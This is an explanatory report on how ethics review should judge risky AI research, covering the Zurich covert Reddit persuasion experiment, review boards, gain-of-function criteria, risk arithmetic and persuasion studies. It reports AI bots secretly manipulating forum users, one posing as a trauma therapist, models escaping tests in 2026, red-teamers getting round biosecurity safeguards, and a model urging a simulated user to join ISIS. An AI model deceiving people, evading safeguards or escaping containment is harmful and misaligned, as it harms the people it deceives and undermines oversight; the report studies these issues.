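The lead researcher applied to the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. The application covered four studies, and only the Reddit study used AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

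The team told participants nothing during the experiment and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments. It could do so because the ethics committee's opinions are not legally binding. The committee reviews a project when the project's leaders apply, and gives a positive, conditional or negative opinion, according to its rules of procedure (University of Zurich, *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich*, 2020). The draft nonetheless described the study as "approved" by the university's ethics committee. A conference reviewer who relied on that word would not have learned that the team had disregarded the committee's advice.

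The team also changed the experiment without going back to the committee. CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the post that revealed the experiment, reports that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers later switched to personalised arguments and a specially trained model. Zurich lets researchers submit one group application for several studies, covering up to four years, before they have settled the details. Researchers decide for themselves whether a later change needs review, by checking whether it alters any of their answers on a checklist.

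This test was badly suited to the change because covert participation and deception were part of the plan from the start, so personalising the arguments would not have altered the answers to those questions. The Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences Ethics Committee's *Checklist to Self-Assess Studies Concerning Their Ethical Safety* (2022), which appears to be the faculty's earlier version, covers sensitive information that researchers ask participants to disclose, but not sensitive information that a model infers. A researcher could have gone through the list honestly and concluded that profiling strangers needed no new review.

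It is also unclear who was responsible for the study. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students worked on it at the time. But the moderators reported that the committee's chair had told them the principal investigator received a formal warning. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, did not know whether to investigate the university or individuals.

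#### The reaction

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university, asking it to apologise and prevent publication. The university replied that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks were minimal, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate. On April 26 the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment.

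Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades, said in The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) that no other ethics violation in internet research came close to this one. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The team decided not to publish and later apologised, and one researcher told a colleague about receiving dozens of death threats. The findings remained available because Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a copy of the draft that its staff had downloaded.

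The researchers argued that they had to hide the experiment because real manipulators do not announce themselves. Critics replied that the experiment was unnecessary. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that laboratory experiments had already found AI to be more persuasive than most people. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on anyone. The team was right that neither method shows how people respond to a hidden bot in an ordinary conversation. But to justify deceiving people, the team also needed to show that the missing evidence would change what platforms or governments did. It recommended that platforms develop better ways to detect bots and verify content, which platforms already had reason to do.

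In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, set out the conditions for research without consent. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, the question must be one that no other method can answer, and the knowledge must be worth the intrusion. Researchers must also explain the deception as soon as possible and let people withdraw their data. Hurst would require researchers to get permission from whoever is in charge of a community before doing research in it, as they must with a school.

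The team could have asked the moderators for permission without revealing the experiment to ordinary users, so asking was compatible with the scientific aim. The moderators say they would have refused, and the team would then have had to find another forum or give up. Hurst admitted that a committee might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist, which is a reason to review prompts and sample outputs as well as the research plan.

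Some of the harm was to the forum itself. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether its members would still trust that they were arguing with humans. A committee that assesses harm to each participant separately can easily miss this damage, because each person may have read only a harmless comment about house prices.

#### What the university changed

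The University of Zurich promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before experiments. The faculty's current form, *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), includes a question about whether a study conflicts with the norms of a platform or community. According to its notes, research can harm groups or society even when it respects each participant's rights. Researchers may still depart from a community's rules if they weigh and justify the ethical consequences.

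The new question would have applied to the Reddit experiment, but the rest of the process is weak. A "yes" to almost any question on the 2022 checklist made an application mandatory, whereas the 2026 form only recommends one. Group applications are still allowed, and the University of Zurich's guide for applicants, *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), still leaves researchers to judge whether a change needs review.

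The committee may also lack the information to weigh a safety justification. The University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025) tells applicants to describe only how they will treat participants and to leave out detailed scientific plans. It also allows deception only if the expected scientific or practical benefit outweighs the deception and no alternative exists. A committee would probably struggle to judge either condition without knowing much about the science.

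### Reviews that consider harm to society

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review examines the risks that an IRB must ignore. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues described its first year in *Ethics and society review* (2021). Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme also write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will address them. Faculty from several disciplines read the statement and may ask for changes. The researchers get no money until they complete the process.

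The first trial of the review was with a large AI grant programme at Stanford. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to use the process again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project. The 58% figure is uncertain (confidence interval 37% to 77%) and reflects researchers' opinions, not whether the process prevented harm. Still, dual use was among the problems the panel raised most often, so the review covered the questions that matter for capability research.

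Review at the funding stage is also well timed, because researchers can still change their plans and have a strong reason to cooperate. But a team can avoid the review by finding other funding, and a company that pays for its own research does not go through it at all. The process also relies on researchers to describe risks that they may not see or want to emphasise. A panel reviewing a persuasion study would need someone who knows how propagandists work as well as someone who knows how to run an experiment.

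#### Conferences

Conferences review ethics after the research is done. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced ethics review in 2020 and required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist. If a reviewer raises an ethical concern, specialists examine the paper and advise the organisers, who can ask for changes or reject it. In 2020 the organisers rejected only a few papers on ethical grounds.

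Conference reviewers can consider misuse as well as the treatment of participants, and the prospect of rejection may influence researchers who need publications. But reviewers see the work after the experiment is over, and often after the researchers have posted the paper online. Companies can also publish their findings in a technical report that no conference reviews.

#### Boards with a veto

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethics review fails because nobody has the authority to act on it. The paper proposes that institutions be able to veto the military use of AI research, but only on defined grounds, such as a credible risk that the work will become part of a weapon. Decisions would be collective and open to appeal, and researchers who refused to take part would be protected from retaliation. Members of the communities most exposed to the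 harm would vote alongside technical experts. Universities could write the veto into contracts, and funders could make it a condition of grants.

Sahoo and colleagues support the idea with a simple mathematical model. If n organisations share responsibility for a project, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is αⁿ⁻¹/n, where α is each organisation's chance of coordinating with the others. With six organisations and α at 0.95, the share is about 13%. With a veto, it is 100% by assumption. The model illustrates how responsibility gets lost in a long chain of decisions, but it is not evidence that a veto would work.

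The proposed veto covers the transfer and deployment of research, but not inquiry or publication. It might stop a university from giving a weapons company a model trained for hacking, but it would not stop the university from training the model. If the veto were extended to dangerous experiments, a board could block a study because of a guess about what others might do with it, which is a problem the Common Rule avoids. Defined grounds for a veto and a right of appeal would reduce that danger.

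If the advice in Zurich to follow the platform's rules had been binding, it would have ruled out undisclosed bots, and the experiment could not have gone ahead as it did. But an American IRB can already refuse to approve a study and still has to disregard misuse of the findings, so a board needs permission to consider misuse as well as the power to refuse. It also needs authority over the researchers, which a university may lose when they leave.

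#### Assessors inside companies

None of these boards has much influence over a company that runs its own experiments. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues discussed a possible remedy, which is to place outside assessors inside AI companies. OpenAI announced an early example that November, an agreement with four outside organisations.

Embedded assessors can see unreleased models and internal monitoring that university boards and conferences would not. To influence dangerous experiments, they would also need to see proposals before training starts and be able to raise objections with someone other than the manager who wants the study done.

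### Government institutes as researchers and advisers

Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test other organisations' models and advise developers on safety. In September 2025 OpenAI said both had examined its ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the computers the agent was using. AISI looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI used the findings to repair its systems.

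This work is itself dual-use research, since a method that defeats a safeguard is useful to an attacker until the developer fixes the problem. Besides testing models, AISI has helped train models to be more persuasive. It also advises others on dual-use research, for example through its protocol for elicitation experiments.

The two roles support each other, because people who run dangerous tests know where such tests go wrong, but they also create a conflict of interest. An institute that regularly trains or attacks models has reason to consider such work acceptable, and one that depends on developers for access has reason to soften its criticism of their experiments. Neither institute can forbid a company or university to run a study, so both need good relations with them to have influence.

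The institutes' own studies get less outside scrutiny than their role might suggest. Review bodies at MIT, Oxford and AISI approved the persuasion experiments, and researchers from all three institutions worked on the study. The university committees were somewhat independent of AISI, but they were involved because the study had human participants and academic partners. It is unclear who outside AISI, if anyone, reviews a test that has neither.

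The US Common Rule covers federal agencies' research on human subjects, so CAISI needs an IRB's approval for many experiments with volunteers, but not for testing whether a model can write malicious code. AISI and CAISI could review each other's riskiest proposals, since both have staff with the necessary expertise and security clearance. This would be a modest equivalent of the independent review body for American biologists.

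## How to judge whether a safety justification is adequate

A board that can refuse a dangerous study still needs criteria for deciding whether to approve it. The most developed criteria come from biology. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) sets out eight for funding work on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are microbes that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent, and that would probably spread out of control among people and cause serious illness. The 2026 ban on dangerous gain-of-function research has overtaken the criteria, but they are still useful for deciding when a dangerous experiment is worth doing, and each has an equivalent for AI.

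| HHS criterion | Question for an AI study |
|---|---|
| Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound | Have people outside the team checked that the experiment can answer its question? |
| The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic | Could an attacker or ordinary development produce this capability without the study? |
| The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks | Is the expected benefit larger than the added risk? |
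| No feasible, equally effective method carries less risk | Would a weaker model, a prompt or a simulated target answer the same question? |
| The team and its institution can work safely and respond quickly to accidents | Can the team secure the weights, confine the model and shut it down? |
| The team will communicate its results responsibly | Who will receive which results, and in what order? |
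| The funding allows continuing oversight | Can somebody monitor the project after approval and stop it? |
| The research is ethically justifiable | Who bears the risk, and have they agreed to it? |

The department's reviewers recommend against funding a proposal that fails any of the eight criteria, so a team cannot make up for weak containment by promising a large benefit. This rule also suits AI research, because a team convinced of its study's importance may be tempted to accept poor security.

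In practice, the second criterion excludes work on threats that nobody would otherwise face, though it looks perverse because it favours dangerous pathogens over harmless ones. An AI team that invented a new kind of attack to study the defence would have trouble meeting this criterion.

Under the fourth criterion, a safer method counts as an alternative only if it is "equally efficacious", so a team can dismiss a method that is slightly less informative but far less dangerous. The third criterion, which matters most, includes no method for comparing benefits with risks.

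### Seven tests for a proposal

A reviewer can turn these criteria into seven more specific tests. The evasive answers below are invented, but readers of research proposals will recognise them.

| Test | A good answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision would the result change? | Names the decision, the person who will make it and the result that would change it | "Our findings will inform policymakers" |
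| Could a less dangerous design answer the question? | Lists the safer designs and what each would fail to show | "Only realistic conditions give valid results" |
| What is the added risk? | Compares the study's outputs with models and methods that attackers already have | "Somebody else will do it anyway" |
| Will defenders benefit before attackers? | Names the defenders, the fix and how long it will take | "Awareness is the first step" |
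| Is the gain more than ordinary capability progress? | Measures both the safety gain and the side-effect on general ability | "A smarter model is a safer model" |
| Is the reviewer independent? | Names someone who can refuse and gains nothing by approving | "Our internal experts are satisfied" |
| Is there a plan for containment, publication and stopping? | Gives written limits, including a result at which work halts | "We will follow best practice" |

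Most evasive answers may well be true, but they are true of nearly every study, good or bad, so they give a reviewer no reason to approve the one under review.

### Which decision would change

The H5N1 bird flu experiments on ferrets show how hard it is to prove that research changed a decision for the better. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) saw no sign that the experiments had influenced preparations for an H5N1 pandemic. Some countries had already been stockpiling vaccine. Scientists at the CDC, the US public health agency, disagreed. They had sent teams to Cambodia because viruses there carried mutations that the experiments had identified.

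In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) answered that nobody knew whether those trips were a good use of resources, because nobody knew whether the strains with the mutations were more dangerous than others. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning mutations, so officials who relied on that mutation would have focused on the wrong viruses.

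An AI result can mislead in the same way. If testers fail to bring out a model's hacking ability, the company may release the model with too few safeguards, and the study will have done harm. A team should therefore subtract the chance of making a decision worse from the chance of making it better. Before the study starts, the team can ask the decision-maker what they would do after each possible result. If the company would release the model whatever the test showed, the team cannot justify the study by its effect on the release.

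Lipsitch and Inglesby also objected to comparing a dangerous experiment with doing nothing. The money and staff could go to other work on the same problem, so the experiment's extra benefit over that work has to outweigh its extra risk. They gave a similar reply to the argument that research often brings unexpected benefits, since safer research brings them too.

### The arithmetic

The expected benefit of a study is p × L, where p is the chance that its result changes a decision and L is the loss that the change prevents. The expected harm is q × H, where q is the added chance of harm and H is its size. On this measure, a study is worth doing if pL − qH is positive, and the best design is the one with the largest difference.

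Suppose a team wants to know whether chatbots are persuasive enough to need new safeguards. It could train a model or prompt an existing one to be persuasive.

| | Training a persuasive model | Prompting an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the result changes a decision (p) | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Loss then avoided (L) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected benefit (p × L) | $5 million | $4 million |
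| Added chance of harm (q) | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Size of the harm (H) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected cost (q × H) | $2 million | $0.2 million |
| Net value | $3 million | $3.8 million |

A reviewer who saw only the training proposal would approve it, because its net value is positive. But the prompting design is better, because training adds $1 million of expected benefit and $1.8 million of expected harm over prompting. The team could still go ahead with training under the HHS criteria by arguing that prompting is not "equally efficacious," since it is a little less likely to settle the question.

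The result depends heavily on the inputs. The training design is worse than prompting if its q is above 0.0012, and its net value falls to zero if q is 0.005. If the decision could avoid a loss of more than $90 million, the extra information from training would be worth the extra risk. These break-even values are often more useful to a reviewer than the team's best guesses, because it is easier to judge whether a risk is above or below one in 200 than to estimate it exactly.

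The formula leaves out who gains and who loses. A company may collect most of the benefit while strangers bear most of the risk, and a positive total does not make that fair. The formula also puts a dollar value on harms, such as a distorted election, that many people would refuse to measure in money. And it is not useful for a permanent catastrophe, where H is so large that even a tiny q outweighs any benefit.

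It also doesn't show how risks add up across studies. If 50 teams each run the training design, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one of them causes the billion-dollar harm, even though each proposal looked acceptable. Researchers would also learn much less from the later studies. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, a 2026 paper, makes the same point about biology. The pandemic risk from one facility in one year is probably low, but by 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air among mammals.

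### How far the estimates can range

Biologists have tried to put numbers on q and H, with discouraging results. Lipsitch and Inglesby did so because qualitative arguments had failed to settle the H5N1 dispute. They started from American records of 4 accidental infections in high-security laboratories over about 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year. They multiplied this rate by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would set off worldwide spread, and got a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each laboratory-year of work on a transmissible, virulent flu virus.

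They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They estimated that it would cause 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, and that the expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The 2 million appears to be a mistake, since their lowest assumptions give about 17 million deaths, which also fits the expected toll of 2,000 better. Either way, the highest expected toll is 700 times the lowest.

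The calculation was meant as an illustration, and it could be wrong in either direction. Laboratories that do this work may be safer than the average laboratory in the records. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included facilities at other security levels, which lowered the accident rate, and standards in some countries are weaker than in the United States.

In January 2015, Fouchier applied similar reasoning to his own Rotterdam laboratory in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. None of the recorded American infections involved a virus, so he began with a risk below 1 in 70,000 per person-year of work. He then reduced that figure for each of the laboratory's precautions and for the nature of the virus, but Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed every reduction.

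| Reason for a lower risk | Fouchier's reduction | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10-fold | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3-fold | The accident records already include vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5-fold | The drugs may not work on an engineered strain |
| Treated staff shed less virus | 100-fold | 5- to 8-fold is more likely, if anyone notices the infection |
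| Quarantine | 100-fold | Exposures can go unnoticed or happen elsewhere |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets | 2-fold | The studies were supposed to reveal the danger to people |

Fouchier concluded that a laboratory infection would spread beyond the worker far less often than once in 33 billion years. Per person-year, his estimate is about two billion times lower than the one Lipsitch and Inglesby had derived from a separate set of American government laboratories. The choice of accident records accounts for a factor of about 700 of the difference, and the six reductions in the table account for the remaining factor of almost three million.

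Lipsitch and Inglesby had the stronger argument, and their reasons apply directly to AI. A record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By a standard statistical rule, after n trials with no accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.15% a year, close to the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. A company that has run 100 dangerous tests without an escape can rule out only escape rates above roughly 3% per test.

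Safeguards can also fail together. Fouchier multiplied the risk reductions from his safeguards as if they were independent, but vaccination, drugs and quarantine all offer less protection if the exposure happens in another building. This can happen when staff send out dangerous material they believe is safe, as they did in three incidents at the CDC. An AI team that multiplies the failure rates of its test environment, its monitoring and its network limits makes the same mistake if one configuration error could disable all three.

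The last row of the table matters most for judging a justification. Fouchier had once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but later argued that it would probably spread poorly among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this argument lowers the benefit of the research along with the risk. If only a quarter of the strains that spread among ferrets are dangerous to humans, the risk of making them falls to a quarter, but when health officials watch for the same mutations in nature, three out of four of their warnings will be false alarms. An AI team is open to the same criticism if it says both that its model is too weak to help an attacker and that its results reveal how dangerous such models are.

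The US government paid for a much larger analysis while it paused funding for this research. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, described an eight-month study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that measured how much riskier it was to work with the modified viruses than with natural ones. The government's biosecurity advisers found the study thorough but noted that there was little data for predicting the likelihood or consequences of an accident (NSABB, 2016). *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites Gryphon's estimate that accidents in American research of this kind have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year, a 50-fold range.

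AI researchers have less evidence than Gryphon had. Models escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but a reviewer would need to know how many comparable tests ended safely to calculate an escape rate.

Comparing designs can still be informative when the absolute estimates are poor. In the invented example, if both values of q are ten times too low, training loses $15 million, while prompting still gains $2 million. If both are ten times too high, training gains $4.8 million and prompting about $4 million. Choosing prompting when training is better therefore gives up less than $1 million, compared with $17 million for the opposite mistake. That is a good reason to prefer the safer design when nobody knows the risk to within a factor of ten.

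The preference for safer methods also has roots in research ethics. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, cite the Nuremberg Code, which allows experiments that risk human life only if safer means cannot achieve the same benefits. The code was written to protect research participants, but according to the ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research*, Lipsitch and his co-authors think its reasoning extends to any research that endangers people. This extension is persuasive because bystanders have usually consented to even less than participants have.

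### Who would use the result first

To estimate added risk or the benefit of a warning, a reviewer needs to know how strong the evidence of misuse is. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts this evidence into three stages. Goldstein was then at Georgetown University and Sastry at OpenAI.

- Plausibility: can the system do the harmful thing at all? Testers who think like attackers try to make it happen once.
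- Performance: how well, how reliably and how cheaply does it work, compared with the tools people already have?
- Observed use: do people actually use the system this way, and if so, who, for what and how often?

Public debate often confuses plausibility with uplift. In 2023 a team at MIT reported that students had used a chatbot to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and get instructions for making them. The report attracted attention from policymakers and the press, and readers took it as evidence of uplift, but it showed only plausibility. As Goldstein and Sastry point out, the team had not checked whether the chatbot was any better than a search engine. Later studies made that comparison, and their results were less clear.

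A team can use the three stages to say what its study would add. For persuasive chatbots, plausibility is settled and large experiments have tested performance, but AISI has seen little malicious use at scale. Another demonstration that a chatbot can change minds would therefore have a very low p. Defenders might learn more from an investigation of real propaganda accounts, which would not require anyone to build a more persuasive model.

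Evidence of actual use has weaknesses too. Propagandists and criminals hide what they do, so investigators who find nothing may have missed it. If researchers wait until misuse is common, defenders lose the chance to prepare early. Experts are also poor at guessing who the attacker will be. In the 1980s, American analysts worried that the Soviet Union would exploit published encryption code to break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

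CSET, the Georgetown research centre that summarised the framework for policymakers, recommends it as a way to check claims about AI misuse. The framework is less useful for judging whether defenders will benefit before attackers do, which depends mostly on whether defenders have something specific to fix. A company that learns of a flaw in its safeguards can fix it before the researchers publish. The public's susceptibility to persuasive arguments can't be fixed this way, so a team studying AI persuasion has to say who will put another defence in place.

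### Safety progress or ordinary progress

Some research makes a model safer only because it makes the model better at everything. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call unintended gains in general ability "capabilities externalities". For example, training a model on users' preferences may make it more considerate, but users also prefer clever answers, so the training makes it more capable too. Greater capability can help or harm safety, and the net effect is unclear.

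One recommendation is that researchers report both how much a method improves a safety goal, such as resistance to attack, and how much it improves general ability on standard tests. A method that improves the safety goal without improving general ability is clearly safety work. If both improve, the researchers have not shown that the model is any safer than ordinary development would have made it.

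Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied this idea to the tests that researchers use to measure safety. Hendrycks is an author of both papers. The team looked for tests that make safetywashing easy. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary capability tests, such as mathematics and reasoning, and put them on a common scale.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of these scores that varies most between models. This is each model's capability score. For the 26 chat models in the study, it captured about 71% of the variation.
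3. Rank the models by capability and by their score on a safety test, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A high correlation with capability means that a safety test mostly measures general ability. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Several well-known safety tests correlated with capability at least as strongly as the capability tests did with one another. The correlation was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, 82.2% for a test of moral knowledge, and 78.7% for MT-Bench, a common measure of how well a model satisfies users. A developer could improve all three scores simply by training a larger model.

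Other tests measured something separate from general capability. Most tests of social bias had low correlations with it. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion, the correlation was −66.8%, meaning that more capable models behaved worse. A small change in a test can greatly change the correlation. The ambiguous questions in a bias test called BBQ had a correlation of −37.3%, but the unambiguous ones, which its designers included to check ordinary comprehension, had a correlation of 76.8%. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and other developers nevertheless presented results on the unambiguous questions as evidence of safety.

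These figures are out of date because they describe models such as Llama 3, which newer models far surpass. The method is still useful, and a team can repeat it with current models. Its cut-off is only a rough guide, because with 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not make a test good, since a meaningless test would have one too.

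Dangerous-capability evaluations should be judged differently. A test of hacking skill should track general ability, and that isn't a reason to avoid running it. It is a problem, however, when a team develops a method that raises the score and calls the method itself a safety advance. The team should report what else improved and who will have access to the method. Capabilities advance little if the team publishes only a measurement and deletes the stronger model, but if it publishes a training recipe that makes any model better at long tasks, the capability gain may be the main result.

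Hendrycks and Mazeika anticipate the argument that researchers must build stronger systems to study their dangers. They answer that many neglected safety problems don't require stronger systems, and that other people will advance capabilities anyway, so safety researchers can wait and study the results. This is a good answer to a university team that wants to push a model beyond anything on the market. It works less well for a company about to release a model, because the company has to find out what the model can do before the public does.

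### Who checks, and what happens after approval

The dispute over H5N1 research shows why a reviewer's independence affects the risk estimate as well as the appearance of fairness. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a personal stake to direct the risk assessment. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field and held a related patent, and Lipsitch was already a prominent critic of the research. Both sides knew the subject well, but each made choices that favoured its own position, so a reviewer who relied on only one side's estimate would also have been adopting that side's conclusion.

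The people who know most about assessing an AI model often work for the company that wants to release it. Goldstein and Sastry think that outside contractors are less influenced by company habits, though nondisclosure agreements may discourage them from speaking up. Goldstein and Sastry also suggest having a third party, such as a government institute, oversee the tests and arrange access for outside researchers.

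One outside reviewer is rarely enough. The HHS policy called for reviewers from science, biosafety, security, law, ethics and public health, among other fields. A comparable group for an AI study would also need someone who can judge whether the research team's computers are secure.

Even a good group will make mistakes, because experiments produce unexpected results. *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis et al., 2023) examined about 7,000 papers on research that adds or removes functions in pathogens. It found that adding and removing functions involve the same methods, and that scientists cannot always predict whether a change will make a pathogen more or less harmful. The effects of training a model are at least as hard to predict.

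An adequate safety justification includes a plan for stopping the work. A useful plan sets a measurable limit, such as a task that no public model can complete, and requires the team to halt if its model reaches that limit. Someone outside the team should decide whether to resume. The plan should also specify what the team will do with the model's weights when the project ends, and which findings it will withhold if they turn out to be more useful to attackers than expected. These decisions are harder to make well once a team has an exciting result.

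### Can such criteria justify anything?

A determined team can adjust p, L, q and H until the total is positive, and it can write a plausible paragraph for each of the seven tests. The best evidence that criteria can still stop dangerous work is the small record of the HHS policy. HHS reports that its review group considered four projects. In 2018 the group accepted two, with changes to raise their benefits and lower their risks, which became conditions of the grants. It found the dangerous parts of the other two, from 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed. All four had already passed a scientific review, so the criteria made a difference.

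Four projects are not many for a policy adopted in 2017. The group saw only what the funding agency referred to it, so the criteria had no effect on work the agency judged outside their scope. The public also had little chance to check the group's reasoning. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) called for a more transparent process, publication of each review in advance and approval by senior officials.

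Publishing the estimates before a study begins would make them harder to manipulate, because a team that later revised one could be asked what changed. If a company gives each of ten studies a 0.3 probability of affecting a decision and none does, either it was very unlucky (the chance is about 3%) or its estimates were too high, and reviewers should discount the next one. They should also doubt the estimates of a team that predicts one containment failure per thousand runs and has one in its first twenty.

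Even when reviewers cannot verify an answer, they can also require it to be specific enough to challenge, such as "less than 1%" with a stated source instead of "minimal."

### Does strict review leave the public ignorant?

The virologist Troy Sutton's experience supports this objection. Between 2013 and 2017, the H7N9 bird flu virus caused almost 1,600 confirmed human infections and killed about 600 people. Sutton found that it sometimes spread between ferrets in neighbouring cages and picked up new mutations as it did. In 2018 he proposed adding those mutations to the virus to test whether they made it more transmissible. Undark reports that after a three-year review, officials refused and allowed him to work only with a weakened strain. His experiments in laboratory dishes identified mutations that changed the virus, but he told Undark, "I still don't know" whether they would help it to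 spread.

A reviewer should count what goes unlearned when a study is refused, but that loss is only the difference in value between the dangerous study and the best safer one. In the invented example, a reviewer who forbids training but allows prompting loses nothing, while one who forbids both loses $3.8 million of expected value. The officials in Sutton's case also allowed only the safer design, but it left his main question open, so their decision was right only if the answer was worth less than the added risk. Michael Imperiale, another virologist, suggested a different approach to H5N1, in which health authorities could stockpile vaccine without waiting to learn which mutations matter.

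The three-year delay would be a more serious problem in AI. By the end of such a review, the model would be obsolete and the public would already be using its successors. A slow review would in effect be a refusal that reviewers never had to defend. A deadline of weeks, with a written reason for any refusal, would avoid this.

Ignorance of a model's abilities is also more dangerous in AI when a company will release the model anyway. If a board forbids a test of a finished model, the model still has the same abilities, and its users may be the first to discover them.

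## The criteria applied to persuasion research

Studies of AI persuasion range from simulations without human participants to projects that train a model to argue better. Studies that intervene more need a stronger safety justification.

### Tests that persuade nobody

Persuasion research is safest when the audience is simulated. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated audience to test whether models will attempt harmful persuasion. Its 600 statements fall into six categories, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence. One model acts as the persuader, and a second plays a sceptic whose belief in the statement starts between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. A third model judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion. Many models attempted persuasion even on subjects such as radicalisation, where they refuse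 direct requests for help. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, tried to persuade a simulated user to join ISIS.

This study's safety justification is strong because the study reveals a specific fault that developers can fix. A safeguard can stop a direct request but fail when the same request is framed as a debate. Kowal and colleagues published their code and reported that jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) made models more willing to comply. An extremist could use this information, but could also learn most of it by trying a few prompts.

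The test measures whether a model is willing to attempt persuasion, not whether it succeeds. Kowal and colleagues argue that failed attempts still matter because someone could try to persuade a great many people at little expense. That is a good reason to repair the safeguard, but it doesn't show how much harm the fault would cause.

Researchers can also study real arguments without taking part in them. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) used posts from r/changemyview, the forum where the Zurich team secretly ran its bots, but posted nothing there. They had three older models answer posts from before 2016 and asked crowdworkers to compare the answers with human comments that had changed the poster's mind. In 83% of cases, the workers thought the model's answer was more likely to succeed. Nearly all the models' answers expressed trust in the poster, which the successful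 human comments seldom did.

A bystander's guess about what would convince someone else is weaker evidence than an actual change of mind. But the archive has been available since 2016, so a reviewer of the Zurich proposal could have asked how much more the team would learn by deceiving people than by using the archive.

Pooling existing results carries even less risk. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. The effect size, g, was 0.02, well below the 0.2 conventionally considered small, where g is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual results.

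That average could mislead a policymaker. The search for studies ended in May 2025, five of the 12 estimates concern GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven concern single messages instead of conversations. The results also varied widely. The AI model, format and subject together explained about 82% of the variance between studies, but with only 12 estimates, a statistical model with several factors can fit well by chance. The analysis gives stronger evidence that older studies disagree than that AI is no more persuasive than people.

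### Tests on volunteers

Simulated listeners are poor predictors of how much people will change their minds. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a 2025 talk, an AISI researcher argued that an automated test can recognise a persuasive argument but cannot predict how well it will work, because that depends on who hears it and what they already think. AISI's influence team therefore prefers randomised trials with people.

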